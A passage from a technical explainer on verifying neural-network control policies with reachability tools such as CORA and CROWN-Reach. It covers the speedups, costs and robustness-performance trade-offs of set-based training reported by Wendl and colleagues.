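| NNV | not verified | 1,903 s | – | – |

Every tool benefits, including those that do not use zonotopes for the whole loop. CORA speeds up the most, by a factor of about 180 in the competition, compared with 6 for CROWN-Reach. Much of CORA's speedup comes from avoiding the recursive splitting that it needs for the standard policy. Developers of CORA designed the training method and implemented it in CORA, so the policy may suit that tool especially well. The competition compares only one policy of each kind, so the size of the speedup may not be typical.

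Wendl and colleagues also tested other tasks, including a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only up and down. They used reachable sets to compute a guaranteed minimum for the total reward under measurement errors. They could verify policies from set-based training with errors up to nine times larger than for policies from the other methods. Adversarially trained policies did well against the attacks used in their training, but their guaranteed minimum was no better than that of standard policies.

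On three tasks, training with the simpler version of the method took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, and training with the version that also uses sets in the critic took four to five times as long. An already trained policy would have to be trained again, which gives up one of reachability's advantages over certificate functions. A set-trained policy can still be unsafe, so it still needs to be verified. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in MuJoCo, Wendl and colleagues could test the policy only with random noise and attacks, because no tool could compute a guaranteed minimum.

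Making a policy more robust can also make it perform worse. In the one-dimensional loop, the policy with a = 1 halves the distance to zero at every step, while the policy with a = 0.5 reduces it by only a quarter. Wendl and colleagues saw the same effect on the quadrotor, where the most robust policy climbed more slowly and reached its goal later. With small measurement errors or none, policies from the simpler version can perform worse than standard ones. Penalising the critic's spread as well recovers some of this performance, but the resulting policies tolerate less error.
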